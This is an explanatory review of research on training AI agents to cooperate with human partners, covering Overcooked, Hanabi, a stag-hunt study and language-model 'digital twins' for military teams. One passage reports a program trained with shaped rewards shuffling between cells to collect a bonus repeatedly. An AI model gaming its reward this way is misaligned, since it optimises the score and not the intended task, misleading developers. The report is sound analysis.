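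Training in new kitchens should help an agent work with new partners, the researchers reason, because private habits depend on familiar surroundings. A habit of always taking the top pot is useless when the pots move every game, so the agent has to learn something more general, like keeping out of the other cook's way. The researchers first tested this in a toy game where two players score by standing on different green squares. Ordinary self-play agents settle on who goes up and who goes down, then clash with a new partner who settled it the other way. Agents trained with shifting squares scored 0.931 with new partners in a layout they had never seen, where perfect play would score 0.955.

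In Overcooked, fictitious co-play agents trained in one kitchen scored zero in 100 new ones. The researchers then had 80 people play with agents in two of the original kitchens. An agent trained in many other kitchens outscored fictitious co-play agents trained in those two kitchens, but scored lower than agents trained there with E3T, a method that makes the training partner partly random.

People nevertheless rated the many-kitchen agent above E3T as a partner, and collided with it least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person who is playing badly can lower the score. A developer therefore has to decide whether the aim is to make more soup or to build a partner that people want to work with. A training score measures only how much soup is made.

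### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues' first attempt to combine the two kinds of variety failed. When they added partly random partners to the changing kitchens, the average score of separately trained agents paired in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that so much variation needed a larger network and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues later got the combination to work with Cross-Environment Co-Play. They first trained six agents by self-play across generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each to form a pool of partners. A new agent then trained with partners from the pool in generated kitchens, so it couldn't rely on a particular partner or kitchen.

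Write S(c, p, m) for the average score when the learning agent c works with partner p in kitchen m. The methods differ in what they average over:

| Method | Partners in training | Kitchens in training | What training maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of the agent | One | S(c, c, m) |
| Fictitious co-play | A fixed pool P | One | Average of S(c, p, m) over p in P |
| Cross-environment cooperation | Copies of the agent | Many, from a set M | Average of S(c, c, m) over m in M |
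| Cross-Environment Co-Play | A fixed pool P | Many, from a set M | Average of S(c, p, m) over p in P and m in M |

In symbols, Cross-Environment Co-Play maximises

J(c) = E[S(c, p, m)] − λL,

where E means the average over random draws of p and m. The last term comes from an extra exercise, in which the agent must predict the next situation from what it has seen so far and its own next action. L is the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened), the same kind of penalty that behaviour cloning uses, and λ sets how much the exercise counts. The partner's move is part of what changes, so the agent can't predict well without some idea of what its partner will do. Scores with unfamiliar partners were clearly lower when the researchers removed this exercise.

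The human trial had 73 participants, recruited online and paid $11 each for a session with a median length of 34 minutes, or about $19.46 an hour on average. After a tutorial, each person was randomly assigned to either the ring kitchen or Counter Circuit, where cooks can pass onions across a central counter instead of walking around it. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six agents in random order, then rated each agent from 1 to 5 on seven points, such as whether it adapted to them and whether it got in their way. The six agents' training methods were Cross-Environment Co-Play, cross-environment cooperation, fictitious co-play, two methods that push the partner pool to be more varied, and one that rewards the agent for working out who its partner is.

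Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher on average than each of the other five, although it had never trained in either kitchen. People also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in the way. This is the best evidence so far for the view, because both the person and the kitchen were new to the agent. Still, each person played only one short game with each agent, which is too little to show how a partnership develops or what happens after a bad mistake.

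The trial also counts against the simplest version of the view, that more partner variety is always better. The researchers measured how differently the partners in each pool would act in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means they would all act alike. The winning method's pool scored 0.30 in the original kitchens. CoMeDi, one of the methods built for variety, lost even though its pool scored 0.43. Partners probably have to differ in ways that matter for the task, and nobody has a good way to tell in advance which differences those are.

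How the older methods rank is also unclear. Jha and colleagues found that cross-environment cooperation beat fictitious co-play, but when Kang and colleagues tested both with unfamiliar artificial partners, fictitious co-play did better in three of the four kitchens they focused on, including Counter Circuit, where it led 107 to 52. Researchers usually run competing methods themselves, and small choices in how they do so can affect the results.

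### Does Overcooked test teamwork?

The main objection is that success in this game may have little to do with understanding a partner. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately by self-play and then paired them with each other. In three of the five original kitchens, agents that did well with copies of themselves did much worse with unfamiliar partners. The researchers then changed only the starting points, beginning further self-play from situations that had arisen when unfamiliar partners played together. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves.

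| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with a copy | Ordinary self-play, with a stranger | Extra starting points, with a copy | Extra starting points, with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

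In the three difficult kitchens, this removed a little over half of the total gap between playing with a copy and playing with a stranger. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from situations the agent never saw in training, and that the game is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. The results support the first claim better than the second, since a gap of 71 points remains in the ring, the kitchen where the cooks have to agree on a direction. But the objection is serious, because an agent may succeed with people only because it can cope with a plate in an odd place, without having learned anything about people.

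To test coordination more directly, they built new kitchens in which only one cook can see which recipe the customer wants. In some of these, that cook can press a button to show the other the recipe, for a small points penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a code that strangers can't read, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one kitchen without a button, self-play agents scored 194 with copies and −30 with strangers, because wrong dishes lose points. Fictitious co-play scored 23 with strangers, though the researchers acknowledge that it might have done better with a larger pool. They tested agents only with other agents, so the results don't show how people would have done.

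These kitchens are closer than the originals to staff work, where the person and the program each have to work out what information the other has. The program that recommends a northern route has fuel figures the officer hasn't checked, and she has information about the crew that the program lacks.

Supporters of the view can fairly reply to the first part of the objection. If agents fail with people mainly because they end up in unfamiliar situations, developers should train them on more situations, which doesn't require human records. Gessler and colleagues' own remedy used none. If the agent works well, the reason hardly matters to the person in the kitchen.

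Some evidence suggests that these agents also learn about their partners. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the internal state of a Cross-Environment Co-Play agent whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and these predictions became more accurate as the game went on. The agent used this information. It put its onion in the nearest pot and left the last one to a skilled partner, but with a weak partner it walked to a pot that needed only one more. When it played with people, its estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported. The researchers say the agent picks up a partner's broad skill but not their particular intentions.

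The reply is weaker on hidden information. Jha and colleagues repeated their toy game with players who could see only the squares around them, and their agent scored 0.74 with strangers, against 0.61 for a population method and 0.03 for ordinary self-play. That is encouraging, but neither player had private information that the other needed. Zhang and colleagues list the newer, harder kitchens as future work. The evidence for the view will come mostly from a game in which both cooks can see everything until someone runs that test with people.

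### What training without people still requires

All of these methods need a simulator. Jha and colleagues trained each agent for three billion steps, which would take 19 years of continuous play at the pace of the 2021 human trial. Their simulator can run that many steps in about five hours. A developer could probably simulate the movement of tankers and the fuel they burn well enough for this kind of training, but much of military staff work consists of arguing about incomplete reports, and simulators for that rarely exist.

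These methods also need a score. Strouse and colleagues say their method requires "a known and fixed reward function", meaning a rule that gives points for every outcome and never changes. In Overcooked, a soup earns 20 points. In an operations centre, the commander may want to save fuel in the morning and keep aircraft near the border by the afternoon. In triage, experts disagree about which outcome is best. Strouse and colleagues warn that if the score doesn't match how people approach a task, the method may produce poor partners.

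The score also limits which partners the training can produce. All 96 partners in fictitious co-play are trained on the same score and differ only in strategy and skill. An officer might override a sound recommendation because the last two were wrong. She does so because she has lost trust in the program, not because she is half-trained, and there is no particular reason to expect self-play on a mission score to produce a partner like her. A developer can write such a partner by hand, as Biswas and colleagues did with their fixed-habit partners in the cooking game. But the developer would have to decide how many bad recommendations it takes before she stops listening and what would restore her trust, and would need to observe some real officers to get those details right.

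## The view that a few human examples can be multiplied

On this view, a developer needs to record only a handful of people, and a program can then produce as many further records, or as many artificial partners, as training requires. Observing a few officers is much less work than recording enough of them to train an AI. Proponents argue that the rules of a task already exclude most of what a person could do, and a simulator can supply those rules. Only recordings of people can show which of the remaining options they choose, but a few recordings may be enough.

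The dispute is over what the extra records contain. A thousand runs generated from five people contain those five people's choices and the designers' assumptions about how people behave in other situations. Generating the runs saves a lot of officers' time if those assumptions are good, but bad assumptions produce a large dataset that doesn't match how real people behave.

### A reward for playing like a person

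Brandt and Dasgupta designed a method to address the shortage they describe. They train a program to play a simple game roughly the way a few recorded people did. They then train a second program to copy the first, and use the second program to generate new runs.

The first stage relies on reward shaping, which means giving a learning program small extra rewards along the way. Developers usually do this to speed up learning, but here the aim is to make the program's play resemble the recordings. After each move, the method adds an amount F to the game's own reward:

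| Where the program is and what it does | Extra reward F |
|---|---|
| In a recorded situation, makes the human's move | 1 − (distance to the goal ÷ largest distance to the goal) |
| In a recorded situation, makes a different move | 0 |
| In a situation no recorded person reached | 0.999 × φ(s′) − φ(s) |

Here s is the situation before the move and s′ the situation after it. The function φ measures closeness to the human path:

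φ(s) = 1 − (distance from s to the nearest recorded situation ÷ largest such distance).

Suppose the program has strayed four cells from the path, the largest distance is 20, and it moves one cell closer. Then φ rises from 1 − 4/20 = 0.80 to 1 − 3/20 = 0.85, and the move earns a reward of 0.999 × 0.85 − 0.80 ≈ 0.049. Moving away again earns about −0.051, so the program can't gain reward by moving back and forth.

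On the path, a program can collect the bonus twice by making the human's move, stepping back and making the same move again. Brandt and Dasgupta report that their program shuffled between neighbouring cells while training in the maze, though the finished version did not.

The formula also assumes that people who get lost head straight back to the usual route. Some do, but others press on or try the next corridor, and five successful recordings would not show how often this happens.

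### Asking a program instead of a person

The second stage uses DAgger, the remedy for compounding errors, but the program from the first stage corrects the copy in place of the usual human expert.

In each round, some moves come from the trained program and the rest from the copy, in a proportion the developer sets. Mixing their moves leads to situations that the trained program would seldom reach by itself. The trained program then supplies corrections for every situation reached. After the last round, the researchers keep the version that scored best in validation and use it to play.

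A thousand runs of 35 moves need 35,000 corrections, which a program can easily supply but a group of medics could not. These corrections are no longer evidence about people, though, because in a corner that none of the five people visited, the "expert" answer comes from the reward formula.

### The test in three small games

Brandt and Dasgupta tried the method on three single-player games. The first is a maze of 20 by 13 cells. In the second, the player crosses a more open map of 20 by 20 cells to fetch a key, then takes it to the goal. The third adds an enemy that patrols just below the key and captures the player if they come within one cell.

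They recorded five human runs of each game, averaging about 35 moves per run, or about 520 human moves in all. They then generated 1,000 runs of each game with each of three methods: the trained program alone, DAgger starting from that program's own runs, and DAgger starting from the five human runs.

To compare a generated run with a human one, they adapted METEOR, a score for machine translation. Each move becomes a "word" made of the situation and the action taken in it, and

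score = (matches ÷ length of the generated run) × (matches ÷ length of the human run).

If a generated run of 40 steps and a human run of 35 steps have 30 matches, the score is 30/40 × 30/35 ≈ 0.64. Identical runs score 1. The table gives the lowest and highest average score against any of the five people.

| Game | Trained program alone | DAgger without human runs | DAgger with human runs |
|---|---|---|---|
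| Maze | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.70 to 0.99 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Open map with key | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Open map with key and enemy | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The bottom row is strange because the trained program alone hardly resembled anyone, yet a copy that learned from its answers resembled people fairly well, even without the human runs. Brandt and Dasgupta don't explain this. Perhaps keeping the best-scoring copy happened to select one that took a sensible route.

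### Could the generated runs replace the people?

Brandt and Dasgupta's experiment doesn't support their conclusion that synthetic data could replace human data when human data is scarce.

The researchers scored the generated runs against the same five recordings they had used in training. A high score therefore shows that the method can reproduce what it was given. A developer wants to know whether the output also resembles people who weren't recorded. The researchers could have tested this by training on four people and scoring against the fifth.

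The near-perfect 0.99 comes from a maze with one-cell-wide corridors and only one route from start to goal, so everyone who finishes passes through the same cells. On a more open map, where people had real choices, the best score fell to 0.75.

The paper doesn't score people against one another, so it is hard to tell how good 0.75 is. It would be very close if two people typically score 0.5 with each other, but if they typically score 0.9, the generated runs are plainly not human. The results do suggest that people varied, because on the open map the same generated runs averaged 0.75 against some people and 0.35 against the fourth. The method mostly failed to reproduce whatever the fourth person did differently. In triage, it could similarly miss the one medic in five who gives more weight to loyalty.

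The human runs also added very little in the second stage. Averaged over the five people, DAgger scored 0.85, 0.65 and 0.72 in the three games whether or not the human runs were included. The researchers conclude that including them increased the similarity, because many of the resulting runs beat the average of the version without them. They also report statistically significant differences between the methods, but with 1,000 runs per method even a trivial difference will be significant. Those runs all come from one trained copy, so generating more of them provides no more information about people.

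In what they call a stronger test, the researchers checked whether the generated play could finish the games, and it did every time. But a program that followed the shortest path would pass too. The data is meant for training AI teammates to work with people, but nobody trained one on it and then paired it with a person. The games had no teammates, so even the original recordings were not interaction data.

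Brandt and Dasgupta say it would be essential to check whether the method extends to more complex decisions, such as those in wargames. Extending it would also be difficult in practice, because the reward depends on the distance from every situation to the goal and to the human path. In a maze, that distance is a count of cells, but there is no comparable count for how far questioning a tanker route is from overriding it. A developer would have to invent the scale, and the generated officers' behavior would then depend on it.

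### Generating partners and steering them towards people

GAMMA, the partner generator that Chaudhary and colleagues later built on, is a more cautious way to use a small amount of human data. It learns to play from simulated partners and uses the human recordings mainly to choose which kinds of partner to practise with.

It is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The first network reads a game and condenses the partner's style into 16 numbers, written z. The second predicts the partner's next move from z and from what has happened so far. For each game, training reduces

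−Σ ln p(move | z, game so far) + β × D.

The sum is the behaviour-cloning penalty again. D measures how far the range of z inferred from the game lies from a standard bell curve centred on zero, and β sets how much that counts. This second term lets a developer draw 16 random numbers from the bell curve and get a plausible partner, which may blend styles that no single simulated partner combined. The training set contained 100,000 simulated games. A new agent then practises with a newly drawn partner each game.

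To steer the generator, the researchers feed the human games to the first network, average the resulting values of z, and move the centre of the bell curve to that average. Imagine that one of the numbers measured readiness to pass onions across the counter, and that people averaged 1.2 on it. Before steering, only about 12% of partners would be at least that ready. Afterwards, half would be. (The real numbers have no such neat labels.)

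The human data has to supply only 16 averages instead of a complete policy, which is probably why *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* could get useful results by assuming just 20 to 50 human trajectories. But because the data supplies only averages, the amount of variety among the partners still comes from the bell curve, whether or not people vary that much.

The researchers also retrained the generator a little on the human games, but this could hurt performance. In an early trial with people, retraining only the second network gave 104 points in the harder of two kitchens, while retraining both gave 34. The researchers suspected that the full model had memorised its few human games. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model largely fixed the problem in later tests with a simulated human.

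### What the human games added

In the main trial, 80 people recruited online played one-minute games of Overcooked in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second adds tomatoes, so the two cooks have to agree on a soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The best simulated partners came from Maximum Entropy Population, a method that rewards the members of a pool for acting differently from one another.

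| What the agent trained with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play partners | 26 | 34 |
| Generator built from those partners | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi partners | 57 | 27 |
| Generator built from those partners | 72 | 35 |
| Maximum Entropy partners | 76 | 64 |
| Generator built from those partners | 81 | 88 |
| A clone of human players | 54 | 85 |
| Generator built from human games alone | 60 | 78 |
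| Maximum Entropy generator, steered by human games | 91 | 93 |

In the harder kitchen, the generator raised the score from 64 to 88 without any human data. Steering it with human games added another 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in the harder kitchen. The paper reports no significance test for either gain. Judging by the reported errors, the 10-point gain is probably real, but the 5-point gain could easily be due to chance.

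Surprisingly, the plain clone, built from a few dozen games, did about as well in the harder kitchen as the steered generator, the most elaborate method in the trial. The clone scored 85, and the generator's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.426). In Counter Circuit the clone was far behind, with 54 to the generator's 91. A likely reason is that human recordings matter most when people have to settle on one of several workable plans, such as which soup to make, because the recordings show what people tend to pick.

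This trial also reversed the 2021 result of Strouse and colleagues, in which fictitious co-play beat training with a clone. The trial's version of fictitious co-play started from 8 self-play agents instead of 32, which may explain part of the difference.

The CoMeDi rows show where multiplying examples stops working. CoMeDi looks for partners with different habits but avoids habits that spoil a game when combined. Onion cooks and tomato cooks spoil each other's soup, so its pool contained no tomato cooks, and neither did the generator built from it. The generator raised the score only from 27 to 35. The researchers call this "garbage in, garbage out", which seems a little harsh, because the partners were good at making onion soup and the generator simply had no tomato cooks to learn from. Similarly, if none of the recorded officers ever overrides a recommendation, blending their styles will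 not produce one who does.

### The comparison that is still missing

The obvious way to test whether a little human data beats none is to pair the same people with the best agent of each kind. Cross-Environment Co-Play has the strongest recent result without human data, but the 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues compared it only with other agents trained on simulated partners, not with GAMMA or the clone-trained agent.

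The closest trial is by Chaudhary and colleagues, whose agent trained only with simulated players. It scored significantly higher in both kitchens than an agent trained with a human clone, and in the harder kitchen it also beat the previous best method, GAMMA's unsteered version. This is good evidence that a well-designed search for difficult partners can make up for the lack of human recordings, at least when compared with a method that uses those recordings crudely. But the trial did not include the version of GAMMA steered by human games, which was the strongest agent in GAMMA's own trial.

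Its statistics also overstate the certainty of the results. One reported p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hard to get from the trial's 40 people if each counts once. The tests probably treated many measurements from the same person as independent. The lead in the harder kitchen is still large enough that it may well remain under a proper analysis.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) doesn't fill the gap either. It compared a new method with GAMMA in tests between artificial agents, but all three training pools were simulated.

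Scores from different trials can't be compared directly. In the harder kitchen, clone-trained agents scored 98 in GAMMA's early trial and 85 in its main one. A difference that large could hide any advantage of human data or make one appear where none exists.

A fair comparison would also need to use the same kind of agent on both sides. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) split an agent into one part that picks the next subtask, such as fetching a dish, and another that works out the steps. They trained one version with a human clone and another with a fictitious co-play pool. The split improved scores with people by more than 18% over ordinary agents. If the agent's design matters that much, a developer can't learn which change to pay for from a trial that changes both the design and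 the source of partners.

None of this requires new methods. Someone would have to train four or five existing agents and recruit perhaps a hundred people to play Overcooked for half an hour, which would cost little by the standards of AI research.

### Staying close to human play

Unlike Overcooked, the card game Hanabi hides a lot of information from its players. They see everyone's cards except their own, and can give each other only a limited number of hints about the cards they can't see. They try to play each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. Hints usually convey more than their literal meaning, so a team needs shared conventions, and the private conventions that agents develop in self-play fail here too.

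Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, handle this by letting an agent improve on human play while pulling it back towards human habits. They begin with a clone, then choose moves by the rule

P(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where π(a) is the clone's probability for move a, Q(a) is the score the agent expects after that move, and λ sets the strength of the pull.

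Suppose people give a certain hint 60% of the time and it is expected to earn 20 points, while another move, which people make 10% of the time, is expected to earn 21. With λ at 10, the agent favours the hint by about 5.4 to 1. With λ at 0.5, the extra point outweighs habit, and the agent is slightly more likely to choose the other move than the hint. A developer can therefore use λ to set how many extra points justify surprising a human partner.

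Varying λ also produces players of different strength who still play recognisably like people. The researchers used this to generate 250,000 new games, which took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors, and trained a better model of human play on them. The original clone averaged 19.7 points when playing with itself, while the new model averaged 21.8 to 22.7, depending on λ. They then trained an agent to partner the new model, with a weaker pull towards human moves, and added a search during play to catch bad mistakes. Multiplying the data this way is more useful than copying it, because it yields stronger players than most of those in the recordings.

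Fifty-six people of mixed ability tested the agent. Each played one game with it, one with an agent trained on the plain clone, and one with a human expert they didn't know.

| Human player | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 14 self-described experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents played better with strangers than the human experts did. But when the strangers were also experts, another human was a much better partner than either agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share well-known conventions, and that few experts play on the website that supplied the training data.

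In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents and averaged 22.2 points with the full method and 21.2 with the simpler one (p = 0.097). The full method is probably better, but the evidence is weak.

The starting point was about 240,000 recorded human games. Hu and colleagues name the need for so much data as the method's main limitation.

### How many games are a few?

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a contest that tests this view quite directly. They built four human proxies for Hanabi as cheap standard partners, kept them on a server, and released a small set of human games. Anyone can train an agent on those games and have it play 1,000 games with the proxies.

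Making the simulated partners took 147,621 games, of which 101,096 had two players and 46,525 had three. If the released games are typical in length, that is about nine million moves, roughly 2,000 times as many as Seo and Unhelkar recorded in their box-moving task.

Even with that much data, cloning alone failed. The three-player clones scored zero in 66% and 76% of their games, because one unfamiliar position led to another. The researchers then trained the clones further by self-play, minimising (1 − λ) times the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus λ times a measure of how far the new policy had moved from the clone. The share of games scoring zero fell below 0.4%. But the two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves in held-out games, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones they came from. A proxy can evidently get better at standing in for a human over a whole game while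 getting worse at predicting single moves.

The released set has 3,079 games, about 2% of the total. These are the average scores with the proxies:

| Training method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Clone alone | Released set | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Human-regularised learning | Released set | 12.8 | 14.0 |
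| Agent trained with a clone | Released set | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Agent trained with a clone | Full set | 22.6 | 18.8 |

Off-belief learning stops agents from developing private codes by fixing how they interpret each other's past moves. In the two-player game, it beat every method that used the small human set. With the full set, simply training with a clone did better. Human data clearly helps, but 1,858 two-player games were too few for any of these methods to benefit much, and developers are unlikely to get that many exercises from an air operations centre.

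All the results in the table carry the caveat that the partners were programs. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate check on their proxies is to have people play with them, and that this remains to be done.

The newest result suggests that recordings may be the wrong thing to multiply. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models that write and test code a description of the basic conventions that human Hanabi players use, and the models turned it into a program that plays the game. The researchers then trained an agent by self-play with a pull towards that program's moves, much as Hu and colleagues had done with a clone. The agent achieved the highest scores yet with the challenge's proxies, and also with a bot that Hanabi players had written to follow their conventions. A year earlier, DeepSeek-R1, a language model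 that chose each move directly, had averaged only 9.9 in the two-player game when given the conventions.

A few pages of rules replaced the recordings, at least when the partners were programs. This worked because Hanabi players had already agreed on their conventions and written them down. Military staffs also write down many procedures, such as how to request a tanker and who has to approve it. But the manual is much less likely to include an officer's own rule for when to stop believing a program, and she may not be able to state it herself.

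## The view that language models can play the human

People often reveal in writing what makes them stop believing a program. They complain online about software that misled them, describe bad calls in memoirs and argue about who should have spoken up. Language models have learned from a great deal of this writing. Supporters of this view reason that a model can therefore play an officer before anyone has recorded a real one, and that a developer can have it play a medic or a customer instead by changing a paragraph of instructions.

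The practical case for simulating people is strong. In *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note that human studies are expensive, that participants are hard to recruit, and that simulation gives researchers control. For example, researchers can make a simulated person more agreeable by changing one line of a program, then rerun the experiment, which they can't do with a volunteer. Simulated people may also answer a repeated questionnaire more consistently than tired volunteers. In *Compound AI for Decision Advantage*, Volkova, Cassani and colleagues (2025) propose simulating insider threats and psychological breakdowns, which no one could responsibly stage with a real crew. Both teams work at Aptima, a Massachusetts company with Pentagon research contracts.

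On this view, a simulated officer will do what a real one would. This is hardest to check in the rare and dangerous situations where developers most want a simulation, because there are few records of how real people act in them.

### How to build one

In the simplest version, the developer writes a one-page prompt with a persona, such as a tanker planner with twelve years' service who distrusts new software, followed by the situation and the available actions (accept, question or override). The model's reply becomes the planner's action, the simulator computes the result, and the developer sends the new situation in another prompt. Repeating this produces a trajectory.

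Volkova and colleagues generate their personas in bulk. A program draws scores for five standard personality traits, including extraversion and agreeableness, from a bell curve. It keeps the traits correlated as they are in large studies of real people. GPT-4o then turns the scores into a life story.

A language model retains nothing from one prompt to the next, so developers usually store facts, skills and past events in a database and add the most relevant entries to each new prompt. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) shows how much other software a simulated team needs. In its system, VirT-Lab, the model chooses whether its character acts, talks or waits. A second call to a language model checks whether the action is possible, and if it isn't, the system prompts the model again.

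The researchers tested each part of the system by removing it while a simulated team searched a building for 35 victims. The full system rescued everyone in 731 steps on average. Without memory it took 1,062 steps, and without help finding routes it rescued only 14 victims before time ran out. When the characters couldn't talk to each other, the team finished in 718 steps. The researchers suggest that the task was too simple to need communication. They are probably right, but this also means the simulated team is not much use for studying teamwork.

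Developers can also train the model further on recorded human choices, which is called fine-tuning. This may improve the imitation, but it again requires human data.

### DARPA's digital twins

DARPA's *EMHAT* sets out a plan to build human digital twins for military teams. The twins would draw on expert feedback, generative AI and knowledge bases assembled by AI, and would work with AI systems on tasks that resemble real operations. DARPA wants the twins to vary so that researchers can see how human-AI teams behave with different kinds of people.

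The programme measures how often the human-machine team completes its task compared with a baseline, and whether the AI adapts to the simulated people's behaviour, both explicit and implicit. For example, a simulated officer might type that she doubts the fuel figures, or she might just take longer over each recommendation. Neither measure compares the simulated officer with a real one, so a team with poor imitations of people could score well on both.

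Aptima's researchers did make some comparisons with people, using data from ASIST, an earlier DARPA programme. Teams of three had searched for victims in the video game Minecraft, with an engineer clearing rubble, a medic stabilising the badly injured and a transporter carrying people to hospital.

Nguyen and colleagues had five language models write the chat of such a team. Each model ran 20 times with each of three prompts, for 100 turns per run. The first prompt described the mission and the roles, the second added chat logs from a real mission, and the third also gave that mission's outcome and presented it as an example to follow. Every model was more positive than the real team, though GPT-4o-mini came closer when it had the extra context. All of the models produced relatively little language that went against authority, which is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate an officer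 overriding a recommendation.

This test was lenient because the logs in the prompt came from the same mission that the researchers used as the standard. The models were given an example of the right answer and still got the tone wrong. But the standard was only one successful team, and another real team might have differed from it too.

Language models' excessive politeness also weakens the claim that they can take on any role. Nguyen and colleagues found that their twins tended to behave in socially acceptable ways, and they partly blame commercial safety measures for the difficulty of simulating hostile or disruptive people. They also doubt that twins will react as people do to a robot's appearance or to an emotionally charged breach of trust.

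Volkova and colleagues then ran 64 simulated missions with GPT-4o-mini, varying how skilled the twins were and how much they cared about the team. To compare the wording of the twins' messages with that of real players, they plotted each message as a point on a map, with similar messages close together. The transporters' messages overlapped most with those of real people, while the engineers' were furthest from them.

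In the simulations, engineers raised fear in the team and transporters reduced it, so the researchers suggest that commanders pair the two. This advice is premature because the model imitated engineers less accurately than any other role, and real engineers may not raise fear in their teams.

Almutairi and colleagues, who included two Aptima researchers, had the twins fill in a questionnaire after each of 20 simulated missions, adapted from the one that ASIST's human players had answered. The twins rated their teams lower than people had on all six dimensions, with the largest gaps in coordination and leadership. The ratings were closest on trust, but the researchers had set trust themselves, high in ten runs and low in the other ten, so this similarity is weak evidence that the model reproduces how people come to trust a teammate.

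Nguyen and colleagues planned a proper validation study that would vary each twin's personality and readiness to trust AI, and the AI's competence and how well it explained itself. They expected twins with a high readiness to trust to start with more trust, but that result would mostly show that the model follows its instructions. A harder test is whether a twin's trust falls as far as a person's would after a third bad recommendation, and whether the same things restore it. Researchers can only check this against people who have had that experience.

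### What the armed forces use

The US Air Force already trains fighter crews against computer-generated forces, which are simulated aircraft and other units. It uses them to save money, according to Dupree, Volkova and colleagues (2025) in *Generative AI Models, Agents and Tools for Multimodal Training Scenario Generation*. A pilot can practise a two-against-two dogfight without anyone having to fly the other aircraft. But these forces represent units on a battlefield and don't show how an officer responds to an AI's advice.

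Dupree and colleagues use language models to write training exercises rather than to play anyone in them. Experts can spend hundreds of hours preparing a large scenario, so the team's system, ForceGen, drafts one from 11,237 existing training files and writes it in a format the simulators can read. People check the result before crews train on it.

Aptima's digital twins were at an earlier stage in 2025. Volkova and colleagues described their framework as immediately applicable, but said their next priority, after testing it on more scenarios, was to move it into fielded systems. They planned to add simpler controls and training for military users.

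### Experts, ordinary people and a stag hunt

A small experiment at the University of Birmingham shows that how well a language model can play the human depends heavily on whom the developer wants to copy. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) used a version of the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters stand on a five-by-five grid with one stag and two hares. Catching the stag takes both hunters and earns each 5 points. Either can catch a hare alone for 1 point, but a hunter who goes for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing.

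The human choices came from an earlier study, in which 30 people with little knowledge of game theory looked at 15 layouts and chose stag or hare for each. Two judges who knew game theory chose as well. Justus and Baber described the same layouts in text to three language models. The prompt explained the points, gave each hunter's distance from the stag and from the nearest hare, and asked for a one-word answer.

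They measured agreement with the judges by Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The larger Llama model matched the judges in 80% of its choices. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The participants matched the judges 53% of the time, compared with 49% by chance.

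| Who chose | Matched the judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 79% | 0.58 |
| Participants | 53% | 0.07 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, nearly always chose the stag and matched the judges only 45% of the time.

Justus and Baber present the two larger models as credible stand-ins for human experts. That makes the models useful to a developer who wants a partner that plays the game sensibly, or cheap examples of good decisions for training another AI. But the people an AI will meet in this game are more like the study's participants, who played differently from these models. An AI that trains with the Llama model will learn to expect a partner who weighs up the distances as a game theorist would, so it will walk towards the stag while its human partner goes after a hare.

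The published results don't include how often the models made the same choices as the participants, but the figures above allow an estimate. There are only two options, so a model and a person agree when both match the judges or when neither does. If their departures from the judges are unrelated, they agree in 0.80 × 0.53 + 0.20 × 0.47 ≈ 52% of cases, close to the 50% expected from random choices. If they tend to depart from the judges on the same layouts, agreement could reach 73%. A more capable model would probably match the judges more often, but that wouldn't bring it closer to the participants.

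The evidence is also weaker than it appears. Thirty people and 15 layouts should give 450 human choices, but the published counts add up to 150. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so asking again about the same layout adds little information.

In a second experiment, they added a line telling the model that it was risk averse or risk seeking. They calculated a score by subtracting the number of stags chosen from the number of hares and dividing by 15, so ten hares and five stags would give 0.33, which counts as cautious. Without the added line, Llama was roughly neutral and Mixtral leaned towards caution. The line shifted both models in the intended direction.

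This is useful for making a varied set of partners, but it doesn't make any of them a good copy of a cautious person. The score counts only the totals, so two players who each choose ten hares can score the same even if they choose them in different layouts.

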